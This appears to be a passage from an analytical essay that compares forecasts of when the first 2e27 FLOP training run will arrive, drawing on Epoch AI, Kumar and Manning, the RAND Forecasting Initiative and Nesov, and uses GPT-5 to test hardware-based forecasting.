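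The uncertainty in Epoch's projection comes much more from spending than from engineering. The largest cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario and $1 trillion in the aggressive one, a factor of 33. Epoch puts the uncertainty in hardware efficiency and training time at a factor of 3 to 10. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their investment, for example because AI progress disappoints. The first model passes 1e28 FLOP in 2029 in that scenario, compared with 2028 in the median one and 2027 in the aggressive one.

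In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) start from total AI compute and divide it among models. They assume that 40% goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They sample the largest model's share of this training compute from a range of about 5 to 50%. They divide the rest of the training compute among models of different sizes, in proportions based on data from 2017 to 2023.

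| By the end of | Models above 1e27 FLOP, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 0–0 |
| 2026 | 2 | 0–5 |
| 2027 | 10 | 1–20 |
| 2028 | 27 | 9–56 |

These counts are for 1e27 FLOP, half the size of a 2e27 run, so the first model above 2e27 could easily come in 2027. Kumar and Manning tested the method on data from 2020 to 2023, and their 90% intervals included every observed count. This is reassuring, but they partly based the range for the largest model's share on data from those same years, so the test is easier than a real forecast.

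Their forecast also depends partly on Dean's. They weight his growth rate of 3.4x a year three times as heavily as the historical rate of 6.3x, for a combined rate of 4.1x, and they use his training shares with one adjustment. They note that public estimates of these shares vary widely. Another Epoch model allocates 90% of compute to training in 2024, compared with Dean's 40%.

### A crowd forecast

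The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. When the question opened in September 2025, the record was Grok 4 at 5e26 FLOP. In December 2025, the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* listed probabilities of 81% for an American developer and 55% for a developer from another country. By mid-February 2026, the American forecast had risen to 85%, and the other was still 55%.

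At 5x growth a year, the record for training compute doubles about every five months. If that trend holds, an 85% chance of a 1e27 FLOP training run before June 2027 implies about an 85% chance of a 2e27 FLOP run before November 2027. The February forecast of 85% for 1e27 FLOP predates Astra, which may already have passed that level.

The 55% for other countries looks high. A 1e27 FLOP run is possible at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, but it would take up the whole site for about 222 days in BF16 or about 127 days in FP8.

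The result also depends on what becomes public. The organisers use developers' statements first, then Epoch's estimates, including those Epoch labels speculative. If neither exists, they consult experts or other research organisations. OpenAI has not published Astra's compute, and Epoch's benchmark method doesn't cover reasoning models. A developer could therefore pass 1e27 FLOP long before the question resolves. The organisers' criteria don't mention number formats, so an FP8 run presumably counts in full.

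These are the main forecasts side by side:

| Forecast | Made in | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | 4e27 FLOP in February 2026, passing 2e27 in autumn 2025 |
| Kumar and Manning | April 2025 | Two models above 1e27 by the end of 2026 (median) |
| Nesov | 2025 | Hardware for 4e27 in BF16 at Abilene in 2026 |
| 5x a year from Grok-3 | 2025 | 2e27 in January 2026 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | February 2026 | 85% for 1e27 by an American developer before June 2027 |
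| Nesov | 2026 | 1.3e27 in FP8 for models of 2026, 6e27 for 2027 |

Josh You, an Epoch analyst, was more cautious than most of these forecasters. In a 2025 interview with Transformer, he estimated that there would be no new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. He also said the old pace of GPT releases was hard to keep up because a model 100 times larger every two years requires ten times more computing capacity each year, which he considered unrealistic. Making the same jump every three years requires about five times more each year, which he thought might be feasible.

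### Testing the method on GPT-5

A forecaster who knew OpenAI's hardware in early 2025 would probably have overestimated GPT-5's training compute. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. Dean's forecast has a model called Agent-0 finishing training in May 2025 with 1e27 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and Epoch estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Estimates for GPT-4.5 range from 6.4e25 to 3e26 FLOP, so 1e27 FLOP was at least three times too high for GPT-5, and possibly more than fifteen times.

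The chips existed, but OpenAI chose to use them for other things. Epoch AI attributes this choice to better returns from post-training. The methods behind reasoning models let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold with the same performance. Epoch illustrates this by comparing $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training for GPT-4.5 with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training under the new methods. It calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

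This explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same methods to a larger model. Epoch argues that OpenAI lacked time. Scaling up post-training takes experiments and high-quality data, and the experiments are slower and more expensive on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to serve, though Epoch points out that it could have trained a small model to imitate a large one instead.

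The effect on OpenAI's other work mattered too. You estimates that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which he calls "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI needed those GPUs to serve users and run experiments. It also had no single site large enough for the run, so it would have had to train across several data centres.

Epoch argued that the pause would be temporary. Post-training could be scaled up with little extra compute only because it started so small. If it begins at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, it equals pretraining after eight months. At that point, tripling it doubles the model's total training compute. Epoch therefore expected the next major model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but noted that a lack of good data or training environments could prevent this.

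Astra, which OpenAI called its largest training run ever, supports the prediction of a return to larger runs. But the old naming convention did not return. Under it, a "GPT-6" would have used 2e29 FLOP, and Astra probably used about a hundredth of that.

The GPT-5 case shows a weakness in every forecast that starts from hardware. A larger cluster makes a larger training run possible, but the developer may have a better use for the chips. Forecasters can reduce the error by considering what else the developer could do with the same compute, although those alternatives can change within a year, as they did when reasoning models appeared.

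### What a compute date tells about ability

A forecast of when the first 2e27 FLOP model will arrive is weak evidence of what that model will be able to do. Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers think xAI lacked its competitors' improved training methods.

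These methods also improve over time, which makes a fixed amount of compute more valuable. Epoch AI cites estimates that they improve by 1.8x to 5.3x a year. If a 2e27 FLOP run is delayed by a year and the developer uses the better methods, it is equivalent to a run of 3.6e27 to 1.1e28 FLOP with the old ones. A delay can therefore make the eventual model better, even with the same compute.

Nesov tries to translate compute into ability by comparing models. He expects a 2028 model to use about 15 times as much pretraining compute as a 2026 model. Allowing for greater sparsity and a shortage of data, he puts the effective increase at perhaps 20 times. He guesses that the 2028 model might be stronger than Claude Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 is stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This gives a sense of the scale, but the compute figures for all the models in the comparison are also guesses.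 He adds that algorithmic advances could upset the prediction at any time.

Some of the compute estimates in AI 2027 depend on its forecast of AI capabilities. The scenario assumes that AI systems will take over much of AI research, so Dean's usage shares for 2027 move compute from training runs to experiments. The share for experiments rises from 6% in 2026 to 35% at the end of 2027. The resulting estimates of training runs are therefore not separate evidence that AI will become so capable.

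There is also a delay between having more compute and getting better models. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argued that developers need time to learn how to run much larger jobs. He expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not obviously slow until around 2031 or 2032.

The dates when sites have enough compute are more reliable for ruling out training runs. Before June 2025, no single site in Epoch's data could have finished 2e27 FLOP in BF16 within nine months. A claim that a model released in 2024 used that much compute would therefore be very hard to believe, unless the developer had trained it across several large sites.
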